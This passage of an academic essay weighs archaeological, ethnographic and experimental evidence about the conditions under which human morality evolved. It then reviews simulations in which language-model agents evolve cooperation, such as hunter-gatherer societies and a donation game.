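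| Baumard, André and Sperber | Many chances to cooperate and to change partners; no firm date | Unfair people lose partners, and generous ones lose resources | Shares in proportion to contribution, whoever the partner is | Differing abilities, cheap search for partners, knowledge of past conduct, no taking by force |
| Choi and Bowles | Frequent conflict between groups in the Late Pleistocene and early in the period since | Hostility causes wars, and groups with more altruistic fighters win them | Generosity to insiders, hostility to outsiders | Groups, inheritable hostility and altruism, wars in which winners replace losers |
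| Boyd, Richerson and Henrich | Groups with different learned norms, over the last few hundred thousand years | Useful norms spread between groups, and genes adapt to life under norms | Cooperation within the group, with much variation and some useless rules | Social learning, enforcement, migration, competition between groups |
| Boehm | Dependence on big game, about 250,000 years ago | Majorities punish bullies and free riders, which favours people with a conscience | Equality among adult men, sharing of meat, dislike of domination | Strong and weak agents, weapons or numbers to equalise them, gossip, collective planning |
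| Kitcher | Small groups with unreliable altruism, at least 50,000 years ago | People agree on rules to prevent conflict, and successful codes spread | Early rules on sharing and violence, then codes that vary and can improve | Partial altruism, harm from conflict, self-restraint, language |
| Joyce | Life in groups where a reputation for reliability paid; no firm date | Selection favours people who treat some acts as forbidden whatever they want | Rules felt to have inescapable authority, with content partly open | Temptations, lasting reputations, agents capable of judgement |
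| Machery and Mallon; Prinz | Evolved norm-learning (Machery and Mallon), or general emotions and intelligence (Prinz); no date for a specifically moral adaptation | Culture turns general abilities into moral judgement | Wide variation around a few rules that every society needs | Capable minds, teaching, and a cultural history in addition to genetic evolution |

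## What the evidence shows about the conditions of human moral evolution

Some of the conditions these accounts rely on, such as group hunting and war, have left physical traces, but others, such as how easily people could change partners, have left almost none. The sensitivity argument's premise that we know little about these conditions is therefore truer of some than of others.

Behaviour fossilises poorly. Waterlogged ground can preserve a wooden spear for hundreds of thousands of years, but a promise to share meat leaves no trace. Archaeologists have to infer from objects what people did, then how they organised it, and then what they thought they owed one another. If ten people killed a horse, the bones would look much the same whether they split the meat equally, gave the most to the best hunter, or lost nearly all of it to a bully.

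### Cooperative hunting at Schöningen

The best-preserved evidence of early group hunting comes from a former lakeshore in an opencast mine at Schöningen in northern Germany. Excavators found nine wooden spears, a lance, six double-pointed sticks, about 1,500 flint artefacts and the bones of butchered horses there. *Revised age for Schöningen hunting spears indicates intensification of Neanderthal cooperative behavior* (Hutson, Bittmann and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 50 horses, while *The wooden artifacts from Schöningen's Spear Horizon and their place in human evolution* (2024) reports 20 to 25 butchered animals. The hunters returned to the shore repeatedly and killed whole family groups of horses, so Hutson and colleagues infer that they worked together. This is hard to doubt, since one person with a spear would struggle to stop several horses from running away.

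The age of the site is in dispute. The first estimate was about 400,000 years, which fitted Tomasello's date for the start of obligatory joint foraging, and later work lowered it to about 300,000. Hutson and colleagues now put it at about 200,000. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. After death, some of these slowly change into their right-handed mirror images, so the right-handed proportion rises with age. To date the site, they measured this proportion in four opercula, the lids that freshwater snails use to close their shells, from the same deposits as the spears. It was slightly higher than in lids from a German site about 125,000 years old and much lower than in lids from sites about 400,000 years old. The comparison assumes that the sites had similar temperatures, because warmth speeds up the change.

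Weingarten, Häusler and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial genomes of Middle Pleistocene horses from the open-air site complex of Schöningen*, reached a different date a few months later. They recovered DNA from the skull of a young horse found close to some of the spears and estimated from its mutations that the horse lived about 360,000 years ago, which they consider more in line with the older dates. But the 95% interval runs from about 192,000 to 500,000 years and includes all three proposed ages, so the DNA is only weak evidence against 200,000 years. The upper end of the interval is also the maximum age the researchers had set in the program.

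Who the hunters were depends on the date. If Schöningen is 400,000 years old, they were probably *Homo heidelbergensis*, which may be the last common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals. If it is 200,000 years old, they were Neanderthals, and most of our own ancestors were living in Africa. The site would then be evidence about a related lineage, which might have started hunting this way independently. Tomasello's account could still be right, because joint hunting may be much older than its best-preserved example. Hutson and colleagues mention two older cave sites, in France and Spain, where most of the bones come from one prey species, but the bones' complicated history makes individual hunts hard to recognise.

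In *Cooperative Hunting and Meat Sharing 400–200 kya at Qesem Cave, Israel* (2009), Mary Stiner, Ran Barkai and Avi Gopher tried to infer how people shared meat from cut marks on animal bones. The marks ran in more varied directions than those from later sites. They suggested that several people had cut meat from the same bone, whereas at the later sites one person may have carved for everyone. This is about as close as archaeology gets to evidence of a rule for dividing food. Even if the interpretation is correct, the marks don't show how much each person was allowed to take.

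### People who survived serious injuries

Skeletons with healed injuries might show that people looked after those who could not contribute. Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man from a cave in Iraqi Kurdistan, lived to about 40 or more although he had lost the use of his right arm, walked with difficulty and had probably gone blind in one eye. Erik Trinkaus and Sébastien Villotte add in *External Auditory Exostoses and Hearing Loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal* (2017) that bony growths in his ears would have made him largely deaf. In *The Child Who Lived* (2024), Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues describe a Neanderthal child from Spain who probably had Down syndrome and lived to at least six. They argue that the mother would have needed help from others.

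David DeGusta objected in *Comparative Skeletal Pathology and the Case for Conspecific Care in Middle Pleistocene Hominids* (2002) to inferring care from survival alone. Wild primates sometimes survive comparable injuries and tooth loss without anyone feeding them. A severely disabled chimpanzee infant in Tanzania lived for almost two years with care from its mother and sister, which shows that care need not involve anything like a moral rule.

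The surviving skeletons may also be a biased sample. Someone whose companions abandoned them after a fall would die with an unhealed fracture and look like anyone else who died from a fall. Healed bones therefore come only from people who survived their injuries, and nobody knows how many others the same groups left behind. The carers could have been close relatives, in which case kin selection would be enough to explain their help. I think these skeletons are fairly good evidence that some Neanderthals helped the disabled, but we can't tell from them whether the carers felt a duty to the helpless or affection for a relative.

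### Stone, climate and language at Olorgesailie

The evidence for contact between groups is better. At Olorgesailie in southern Kenya, people made large handaxes for about 700,000 years, nearly always from stone found within 5 km. *Long-distance stone transport and pigment use in the earliest Middle Stone Age* describes later sites, from about 320,000 to 295,000 years ago, where people made smaller tools and used red pigment. Potts, Dommain and colleagues (2020), in *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution*, report that much of the obsidian at these sites came from sources 25 to 95 km away, in several directions.

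The excavation's leader explains in *The onset of human innovation, social networks, and the use of color* (2018) why his team thinks the obsidian passed from group to group. He argues that people who carried it across such terrain themselves would have chipped it down to tiny fragments on the way, yet some of the sites contained very large quantities. This is a reasonable argument, but people could also have made special trips to get it. *Specialised and persistent raw material procurement by humans in the Middle Pleistocene* (2026) describes places at Jojosi in South Africa that people visited briefly and repeatedly to get stone between about 220,000 and 110,000 years ago.

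Long transport is also older than the Olorgesailie sequence suggests. According to *Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers* (2025), toolmakers at Nyayanga, also in Kenya, carried stone up to 13 km at least 2.6 million years ago. That is more than twice the typical distance for the much later Olorgesailie handaxe makers. Distance therefore depends partly on where the good stone is, and is a poor measure of how sociable people were. But 95 km is far even compared with Nyayanga, and some exchange between groups seems likely. If so, neighbours were on good enough terms to trade at least sometimes, though nobody can tell whether they were friends, in-laws or wary strangers.

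A more variable climate is one of Gudmunsen's candidates for the special conditions behind human morality, and the same region has a good climate record. Potts and colleagues drilled a 139-metre sediment core about 24 km from the archaeological sites. From about a million years ago until 470,000 years ago, the basin usually held a freshwater lake, and its nine dry episodes covered only about 5% of that period. Between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, it dried out eight times. From about 400,000 years ago, fresh water, grassland and tree cover began to fluctuate more, and around 85% of the region's mammal species were replaced by others. Recent foragers tend to widen their exchange networks when food is unreliable, so Potts and colleagues suggest that unreliable resources favoured the new way of life.

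Erosion has removed the layers at Olorgesailie from between about 500,000 and 320,000 years ago, when the tools changed, so the new behaviour could have begun up to 100,000 years before the fluctuations increased or up to 80,000 years after. Researchers have interpreted a core from a basin less than 20 km away as a record of steady drying, so even neighbouring valleys may have had different histories. Potts and colleagues don't claim that our species or its new technology originated in the region, and they want others to test their idea elsewhere.

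Potts's team also hypothesised that distant groups needed symbolic communication, probably language, to keep up their links, but no one has direct evidence of speech from that time. *Linguistic Capacity Was Present in the* Homo sapiens *Population 135 Thousand Years Ago* (2025), by Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues, uses genetic studies to estimate a minimum age for the capacity for language. All living human populations have this capacity, and the studies suggest that they began to separate about 135,000 years ago. If the capacity evolved only once, it must be at least that old. This argument gives only a latest date, so it doesn't show whether the capacity existed by about 250,000 years ago, when Boehm's coalitions needed to discuss rules.

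### Who lives with whom

Researchers can count people in living societies, which they can't do at an archaeological site. Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011) analysed who lived together among 5,067 people in 32 present-day foraging societies (*Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure*). Both men and women could stay in the group they grew up in or leave it, adult brothers and sisters often lived together, and most members of a band were not genetically related. Hill and colleagues concluded that kin selection cannot explain the extensive cooperation in these bands.

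Under Hamilton's rule, if the average relatedness between two members of a band were 0.05, indiscriminate help would spread only if it benefited the recipient more than 20 times what the helper gave up. But someone who lives with one full sibling and 26 unrelated adults has an average relatedness to them of about 0.02, and could still give most of their help to the sibling. Many of the unrelated adults would also be in-laws, who have an interest in the same children. Low average relatedness is therefore strong evidence against kin selection as the whole explanation of cooperation in these bands, but kin selection could still explain a considerable part of it.

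Hill and colleagues give a "mean experienced band size" of 28.2 adults, which is the size of the band that the average adult lives in. This is larger than the average band size because more people live in large bands. If one band has 10 adults and another has 40, the average band size is 25, but the average adult lives in a band of 34. A simulation in which every band had 28 adults would therefore make the groups somewhat too large.

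Ancient DNA offers a direct check for a few places. Laurits Skov and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic Insights into the Social Organization of Neanderthals*, studied a group that lived in a Siberian cave about 54,000 years ago. It included a father and his teenage daughter, and its genetic diversity suggests a community of only 10 to 20 people, with women moving between communities more often than men. Martin Sikora and colleagues (2017), in *Ancient Genomes Show Social and Reproductive Behavior of Early Upper Paleolithic Foragers*, found that modern humans buried together at Sunghir in Russia about 34,000 years ago were not close relatives. The Sunghir result fits Hill's pattern, and the Neanderthal result fits it less well. Both groups lived long after the period that the theories of moral evolution require evidence from, 250,000 to 400,000 years ago.

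Free movement between bands lets people leave bad partners, but it doesn't establish that they choose partners for their cooperativeness, as accounts based on partner choice propose. Kristopher Smith and colleagues studied mobility and cooperation among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Mixing* (2018). They visited 56 camps over six years and had people decide how much honey to contribute to a shared pot. Some camps were consistently more generous than others, but generous people didn't tend to move in with other generous people. People's generosity changed with that of the camp they lived in, which looks more like conformity to local norms than partner choice. The study didn't rule out that people choose whom to hunt or share food with inside a camp.

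### Whether living foragers resemble ancient ones

This evidence helps a designer only if living foragers resemble the people among whom morality evolved. In *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm started with 339 foraging societies described by anthropologists and excluded those he thought unlike ancient ones, such as societies that hunted on horseback, traded furs, depended on missions or lived in settled villages on stored food. About 150 remained, and he had coded detailed reports on 50 of them. Reports on roughly half of those 50 described people executing a member of their own group. He thought the true figure was higher because people had good reason to hide executions from colonial officials.

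Excluding fur traders from a modern sample of foragers is sensible, because the fur trade with Europeans did not exist 100,000 years ago. Excluding settled foragers is riskier, because they are the most likely to have chiefs. Suppose that 60 of every 100 ancient societies were mobile and egalitarian and 40 were settled and ruled by chiefs. A researcher who removed all the settled societies from a modern sample would find equality everywhere. The result would be the same if the ancient proportions had been reversed. The sample can therefore show what mobile foragers have in common, but not whether most ancient people were mobile foragers.

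In *Human Social Organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022), Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argue that anthropologists have studied a biased sample of foragers. Farmers and states had taken most of the productive land by the time anyone wrote about foragers, and many of those who remained lived in deserts or dense forests, where large settlements are difficult to feed. Before farming, foragers also had access to rich coasts and rivers. In more recent times, foragers in such places sometimes lived in large, permanent and unequal communities. The Calusa of Florida, for example, lived mainly by fishing and had a king. Singh and Glowacki think that Late Pleistocene societies varied a great deal, with neither the small egalitarian band nor the kingdom as the one ancestral form.

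The best reason to resist Singh and Glowacki's conclusion is that there is little direct evidence of large settled societies from early in the Late Pleistocene. The sea was at times more than 100 metres lower than it is now, so many of the coasts where such societies might have lived are under water. This could explain why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that the societies existed. An unstable climate may also have made permanent settlements hard to sustain. I think Singh and Glowacki are right that nobody should assume ancient people all lived in the same kind of society, but the proportion who lived in unequal ones remains a guess.

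Mobile and settled foraging would have favoured different moralities. A family that depends on a store of dried fish loses it by leaving, so a chief can demand more before the family goes. *Living with Kin in Lowland Horticultural Societies* (2013), a study of 34 societies in the Americas that grow food in gardens, notes that horticulturalists generally have larger and more settled groups, more political inequality and more conflict than foragers. If settled foragers were common in the past, obedience to superiors may have as long a history as resistance to bullies.

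### How much war there was

In *Did Warfare among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), Samuel Bowles collected estimates of the share of deaths caused by war at 15 archaeological sites and in eight foraging societies. The average was about 14% in each set. Bowles calculated that this was enough for competition between groups to spread behaviour that helped the group at considerable loss to the individual.

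The figures range from none at a site in Niger to 46% at Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan. The archaeological sites also date from the very end of the Late Pleistocene or later. In *New Insights on Interpersonal Violence in the Late Pleistocene* (2021), Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined the Jebel Sahaba skeletons and dated them to between about 18,600 and 13,400 years ago. Of 61 people, 41 had at least one wound, and some had both healed and unhealed wounds, which suggests repeated raids and ambushes rather than the single massacre archaeologists had once suspected. This is convincing evidence of violence over many years, but only in one place and after more than 90% of the Late Pleistocene had passed.

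In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg concluded that most killings among mobile foragers are homicides and that war is not typical of them. They recorded 148 lethal events in 21 mobile foraging societies. A lone killer was responsible for more than half, and almost two thirds resulted from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Nearly half of the events came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

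The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Bowles estimated the share of all deaths caused by war, while Fry and Söderberg counted lethal events. In a society with nine murders of one person each and one raid that kills nine people, war accounts for 10% of the lethal events but half of the violent deaths, and selection depends on deaths. Unlike Bowles, Fry and Söderberg also left out settled foragers, who tend to fight more, so their result depends on the same disputed assumption as Boehm's. Many of the societies in both studies lived near armed outsiders or under colonial rule, which could have increased or suppressed violence.

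Even perfect counts of wounds would not show why people were killed. A skeleton with an arrowhead in its spine may be that of someone killed in a raid, murdered by a jealous neighbour or executed by their own band for bullying. A death in a raid would support Choi and Bowles's account, while an execution would support Boehm's. Bowles's calculation also depends on how much neighbouring groups differed genetically, and the free movement between bands that Hill and colleagues describe would tend to reduce those differences.

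### Monkeys and babies

If other primates object to unfairness, the trait may be older than humans, and a designer could learn about its origins from several species. In *Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (2003), Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal seemed to find this objection in capuchin monkeys, which they had taught to exchange a small stone for food. The monkeys nearly always accepted cucumber when a neighbour received cucumber too. When the neighbour received a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the monkeys refused to complete the exchange about half the time.

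Later experiments gave mixed results. A simpler explanation is that a monkey that has seen a grape rejects cucumber because it hoped for something better from the experimenter, whatever its neighbour gets. Oded Ritov and colleagues combined 23 studies of 18 species, with 60,430 observations, in *No Evidence for Inequity Aversion in Non-Human Animals* (2024). Overall, giving another animal something better did not make an animal more likely to refuse its food. The analysis covers only experiments in which an animal accepts or rejects an offer, so animals could still show a sense of unfairness in some other way. But the original capuchin result is no longer good evidence that humans inherited a dislike of unequal rewards.

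If other primates lack the trait, it probably arose after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Nobody can then compare several living species to find out what favoured it, which makes the trait harder for a designer to reproduce.

Babies offer another way to look for evolved moral dispositions, since they have had little time to learn. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants then chose between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Twelve infants choosing at random would all pick the helper about once in 4,000 tries.

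The ManyBabies project, a collaboration between infant laboratories, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report results from 37 laboratories, which tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 in the analysis. Among those who saw the climber helped or hindered, 49.3% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The infants watched videos instead of the live show used in the original study, which may have weakened the effect. The preference may also appear at a later age or be too small to detect reliably. For now, the hill experiment is not a sound basis for claims about innate moral judgement.

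A successful replication would have supported the view that people are born ready to prefer helpers. But it would not have shown a designer which ancestral conditions produced that preference, because Tomasello, Baumard and Boehm could all explain it.

### What present-day moralities have in common

Widespread moral values might be evidence of a shared past. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic reports on 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. They found 962 passages containing such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired someone who openly stole from others to show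 dominance.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies in *Moral Universals* (2024). They compiled a dictionary of words connected with each value and used a program to count them. They found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with small differences by region and by how societies got their food. The program's results agreed reasonably well with the earlier hand-coding. But counting words is a crude method, because "brave" may appear in praise, in blame or in a remark about a foreign missionary, and the counts don't show who was expected to be brave for whom.

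These studies are good evidence that human moralities overlap, at least on cooperation. They provide less evidence about the rest of morality, because the researchers looked only for seven cooperative values and would have missed a universal rule about food or burial. The values are also very general. A society that splits meat equally and one that rewards the best hunter can both count as dividing resources fairly, although Boehm's and Baumard's accounts differ on this point.

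The overlap also does not show which evolutionary history produced it. People may share a value because they inherited a disposition from common ancestors, because every society faces similar problems, or because neighbours, traders and missionaries spread it. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If Tomasello's and Boehm's accounts both gave a 95% chance that nearly every society values returning favours, finding that nearly every society does would not change their relative probability. Deference to superiors may not distinguish the two accounts either. It fits poorly with the long history of pulling down would-be leaders that Boehm describes, but many of the societies studied are farming societies with chiefs or kings, which may have acquired that value in the last few thousand years.

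Cofnas argues that all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are at best "how-possibly" explanations, which describe how a belief could have arisen without showing that it did arise that way. That seems right for the full accounts, but parts of them can be tested. For instance, if archaeologists found no sign of joint hunting before 200,000 years ago at many well-preserved sites, that would cast serious doubt on Tomasello's first step.

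### How well each condition is known

The evidence narrows the range of possible pasts more for some conditions than for others. A simulation of the last 50,000 years can reasonably start with small residential groups that include many non-relatives and have contact with other groups. There is much less evidence about how hard it was to leave a bad partner or what happened to people who broke a rule. In the models described earlier, those conditions determined whether partner choice produced fair shares and whether punishment could hold a norm in place. The ignorance premise is therefore well supported for anyone who wants to reproduce human moral content. How strongly it applies to moral capacity is less certain, because nobody knows how many of these details the capacity depended on.

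The grades below cover the last 400,000 years. A condition counts as well constrained if evidence from several regions and most of that period would let someone building a simulation choose a setting for it with confidence. None of the seven conditions meets this standard. A condition counts as partly constrained if the evidence rules out many settings for at least part of the period.

| Condition | Grade | Best evidence | What a simulator would still have to guess |
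|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | Partly constrained | Bands of a few dozen adults among living foragers; 10 to 20 people in one Neanderthal community | How common large, settled communities were |
| Relatedness | Partly constrained | Many unrelated adults in living bands and at Sunghir; close relatives in the Siberian cave | Relatedness before about 54,000 years ago, and how it varied |
| Mobility | Partly constrained | Obsidian from 25 to 95 km away at Olorgesailie; free movement between living bands | Whether people or only the stone travelled, and how often families moved |
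| War | Partly constrained for the last 20,000 years, nearly unconstrained before | Wounds at Jebel Sahaba; Bowles's average of about 14% of deaths, with a range from 0 to 46% | How often earlier groups fought, and how much they differed genetically |
| Punishment | Nearly unconstrained | Reports of executions in roughly half of Boehm's 50 societies | When it began, what it was for, and whether it came before conscience |
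| Partner choice | Nearly unconstrained | People in living bands can leave, but generous Hadza did not gather in the same camps | How many alternative partners people had, and what they lost by switching |
| Language | Partly constrained | A latest date of about 135,000 years ago, inferred from when populations separated | When it began, and whether early speakers could discuss rules |

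## Simulations of moral evolution with language-model agents

A simulation of Boehm's account would need agents that can gossip and agree on a plan, which the robots and digital organisms described earlier could not do. In the last few years, researchers have built such agents by having a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) make each agent's decisions.

In a classical simulation, the programmer writes a strategy such as Tit for Tat as a rule, or lets a string of numbers set the connections in a small network. In a simulation with language-model agents, the program describes an agent's situation in words, including its health, what its neighbours did and what they said to it. It sends this description to a language model with a prompt containing standing instructions. The model returns reasoning, notes for the agent's memory and an action, and the program works out what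 happens. The programmer doesn't have to decide in advance what an agent does when an ally keeps a whole carcass. The agent might complain, wait, forgive the ally or recruit others to take revenge. But it is harder to say where the behaviour came from, because the model also draws on everything it learned from human writing.

### A hunter-gatherer society made of text

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of moral evolution using this method. An earlier version with the same title (2025) had a different result in one setting.

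Each run starts with eight agents, each with 20 points of health. An agent can hold up to 40 points and dies when its health reaches zero or when it reaches the age of 20 time steps. Plants are safe to gather and restore three points each. According to the agents' instructions, an animal yields about 13 points, but a hunter loses four if an attack fails, and a kill in one round is likely only if about four agents hunt together. Whoever strikes the last blow gets all the meat and decides whether to share it. Agents can also talk, give health away, rob, fight and reproduce. A parent loses ten points by having a child, and the child starts with about three, so it will probably die unless someone feeds it.

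The prompt gives each agent one of four moral types, and there are two agents of each type at the start. Selfish agents try to live long and have many children but do nothing for them. Kin-focused agents look after their relatives and may treat everyone else as they like. Reciprocal agents help those who would help them in return. Universal agents care about everybody and never rob or fight, even in revenge. The types come from the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle, in which moral concern spreads from oneself to kin and then to others.

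A child inherits its parent's type without mutation, so a fifth type can't appear and a type that dies out can't return. The founders start at age ten and are all dead by about the tenth step, so a type can last the full 80 steps only through the founders' descendants.

Zhou and colleagues ran the baseline setting eight times and each of three variants four times. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents had two rounds of talk before each round of hunting or gathering, and they could see one another's moral types. One variant halved the abundance of food, another allowed only one round of talk, and the third hid the moral types. The table gives the number of runs in which each type had at least one living member at step 80.

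| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Everyone died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline because their families could support themselves. A gift of health is worth no more points to the recipient than to the giver, which was the obstacle to sharing in Spronck and Berendsen's society. But a parent about to die of old age gives up nothing by passing its remaining health to a child, because it would lose that health anyway. In harder conditions, giving to kin could end a family. In one run with a single round of talk, a kin-focused parent fell from 15 points to 5 by reproducing, then gave 2 of those to the newborn. The parent starved within six steps, and the child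 died soon afterwards.

When food was scarce, reciprocal agents used the visible labels to keep selfish agents out of their hunts. In one run, a reciprocal agent proposed at the first step that the others eliminate both selfish agents, and by step 15 both were dead without offspring. The selfish agents had made this easier by fighting each other. One had attacked the other from the second step onwards, reasoning that an agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor. Zhou and colleagues call this self-purging and point out that they did not prompt the agents to do it.

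### How the cost of judging others changed the winner

Two of the variants made it harder for agents to find out whom to trust or to agree on a joint hunt. An agent spends part of its short life assessing another and may judge it wrongly, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a "cost of moral judgment."

Judging partners is sometimes not worth the time, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has time for ten hunts, gains 4 points from a hunt with an honest partner, and loses 2 from a hunt with a cheat. If it hunts with anybody, it scores 40 points minus 6 for each cheat it meets. If it first uses the time for three hunts to check partners, and so never hunts with a cheat, it scores 28. Checking gives a higher score only if more than two of the ten partners would have cheated.

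When the types were hidden, reciprocal agents had to infer them from behavior and sometimes excluded agents who would have cooperated. Universal agents helped everyone, so they had no need to judge, and they never did anything that others could mistake for aggression. They survived in all four runs. Hiding the types did not save the selfish agents. Others recognized them by their behavior, but took about 30 steps longer to exclude their families.

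Limiting talk to one round hurt only the kin-focused agents. They required a firm promise before joining a risky hunt with non-relatives, and one round was often too short to get one. Universal agents joined without a promise, and reciprocal agents could use the labels to identify safe partners.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues reported that selfish agents took over when talking used up a lot of agents' resources, because the more moral agents spent too long negotiating while the selfish ones looked for food. That version used the language model GPT-4.1-mini and described example runs. The 2026 version used GPT-5-mini and repeated each setting, and selfish agents survived in one of four runs with the same setting. Its ethics statement still includes the old result as a finding. The reversal could be due to the change of model, other changes in the simulation or luck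 in the original runs.

### What twenty runs can establish

The best-supported result is the decline of the kin-focused type. It survived in six of eight baseline runs and in none of the eight runs with scarce food or little talk. If the setting made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would occur about once in 300 times. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because it comes from pooling two settings after the results were known, but the effect is probably real.

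Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. In each of the two harsher settings, reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two. Universal agents survived in half of the sixteen runs without hidden types and in all four runs with them, but a type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive four out of four about 6% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting, but selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones in the baseline and outlasted the kin-focused type in the two harsher settings. They estimate that a full run costs about $38, so a few thousand dollars could pay for enough runs to settle many of these questions.

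More runs would not remove the effects of two design choices. The first is the absence of mutation. In the theory of indirect reciprocity, agents who help everybody can make cooperation unstable. When there are no cheats, they do as well as agents who refuse to help cheats, so their numbers can drift upwards until cheating becomes advantageous again. In this simulation, selfish agents can't reappear once they have died out, so universal agents don't face the danger that the theory predicts for them.

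The other choice is that the visible labels are always true. A reciprocal agent that favours others with the reciprocal label behaves much like the carrier of a green-beard gene. In the Avida experiments, green-beard donors lost out to organisms that gave just enough to qualify for help. In this simulation, no descendant can keep the label and give less. The simulation would be a much harder test of both moralities if a child's type could change slightly and agents could lie about their type.

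### Cooperation across generations of language models

An earlier experiment did let the strategies change. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donation game. Each agent writes a strategy, starts with 10 units of a resource and plays 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. The donor gives up any amount, and the recipient receives double. The donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on up to three rounds back. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor and only reputation can support giving.

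After the game, the richer half of the group survives. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice, and each writes a modified version. The cycle continues for ten generations. Because the evolving strategies are text, this is a model of cultural evolution. The strategies became more elaborate over time. One first-generation agent began by giving 40% and then matched the average of the donations it could see. A tenth-generation agent in a group using the same model began at 62%, gave different weights to the three past donations, and had a separate rule for stingy partners.

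Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three language models, which newer models have since replaced. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations on average. Groups of GPT-4o agents gave less and less in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in several runs and then collapsed. The rules were the same each time, so the differences came from the underlying model. Changing the payoffs mattered less, since the same broad pattern appeared when recipients got one and a half or three times the donation.

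The effect of punishment also varied by model. In a second version, donors could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents hardly ever did so and became somewhat richer. Gemini agents punished in about 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

Even the Claude groups failed to establish cooperation in two of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its resources in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation fails if initial generosity is below some threshold, which would be another case of two basins of attraction. The idea is plausible, given how the stag hunt works, but five runs are weak evidence. Even if the first generation's generosity had no influence, the three successful runs would have the three most generous first generations one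 time in ten. An experimenter could test the idea better by choosing the first generation's strategies instead of leaving them to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the change was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies slightly more generous when it rewrites them, giving will increase even if generous agents have no advantage. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and say their experiment doesn't rule it out.

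### Later experiments and a useful control

Later work examines mechanisms familiar from the classical models. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) gives language-model agents the punishment strategies from Boyd and Richerson's model and has them play the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and everyone is tempted to order the expensive dish. It tests whether the norms that emerge match those in the mathematical model. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies gossip because models of reputation usually fix the norms in advance and often assume that somebody monitors everyone. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the study of cooperation to newer language models from several developers.

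An experiment on arithmetic is useful for studying moral evolution because it shows that selection for one trait can reduce another. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created populations of 20 agents that differed only in their prompts and had them answer multiplication problems for 25 rounds. Agents that ran out of money were removed, and the language model wrote new prompts by varying those of the most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and were not told that they could go bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another market charged for each word fragment the agents wrote. Accuracy there fell to 10%, although the market did not penalise it, because agents that wrote less also calculated less accurately.

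Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version in which agents were removed and copied at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, this increase was not statistically significant, but it was half as large as the increase under selection. Without the neutral version, readers would have attributed the whole change in the first market to selection. The donation game could be tested the same way by choosing survivors at random. If the agents still became more generous, the cause would be the model's rewriting tendencies.

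### Whether the agents already have a human morality

Developers train language models on a great deal of human writing, including scripture, fairy tales and quite possibly papers on the donation game, so a population of language-model agents starts out with human moral ideas. When a simulated hunter objects that the one who made the kill kept the whole carcass, the idea that this is unfair came from people. Simulations like these can show which existing dispositions survive in a given world, but they are poor evidence of how such dispositions arise.

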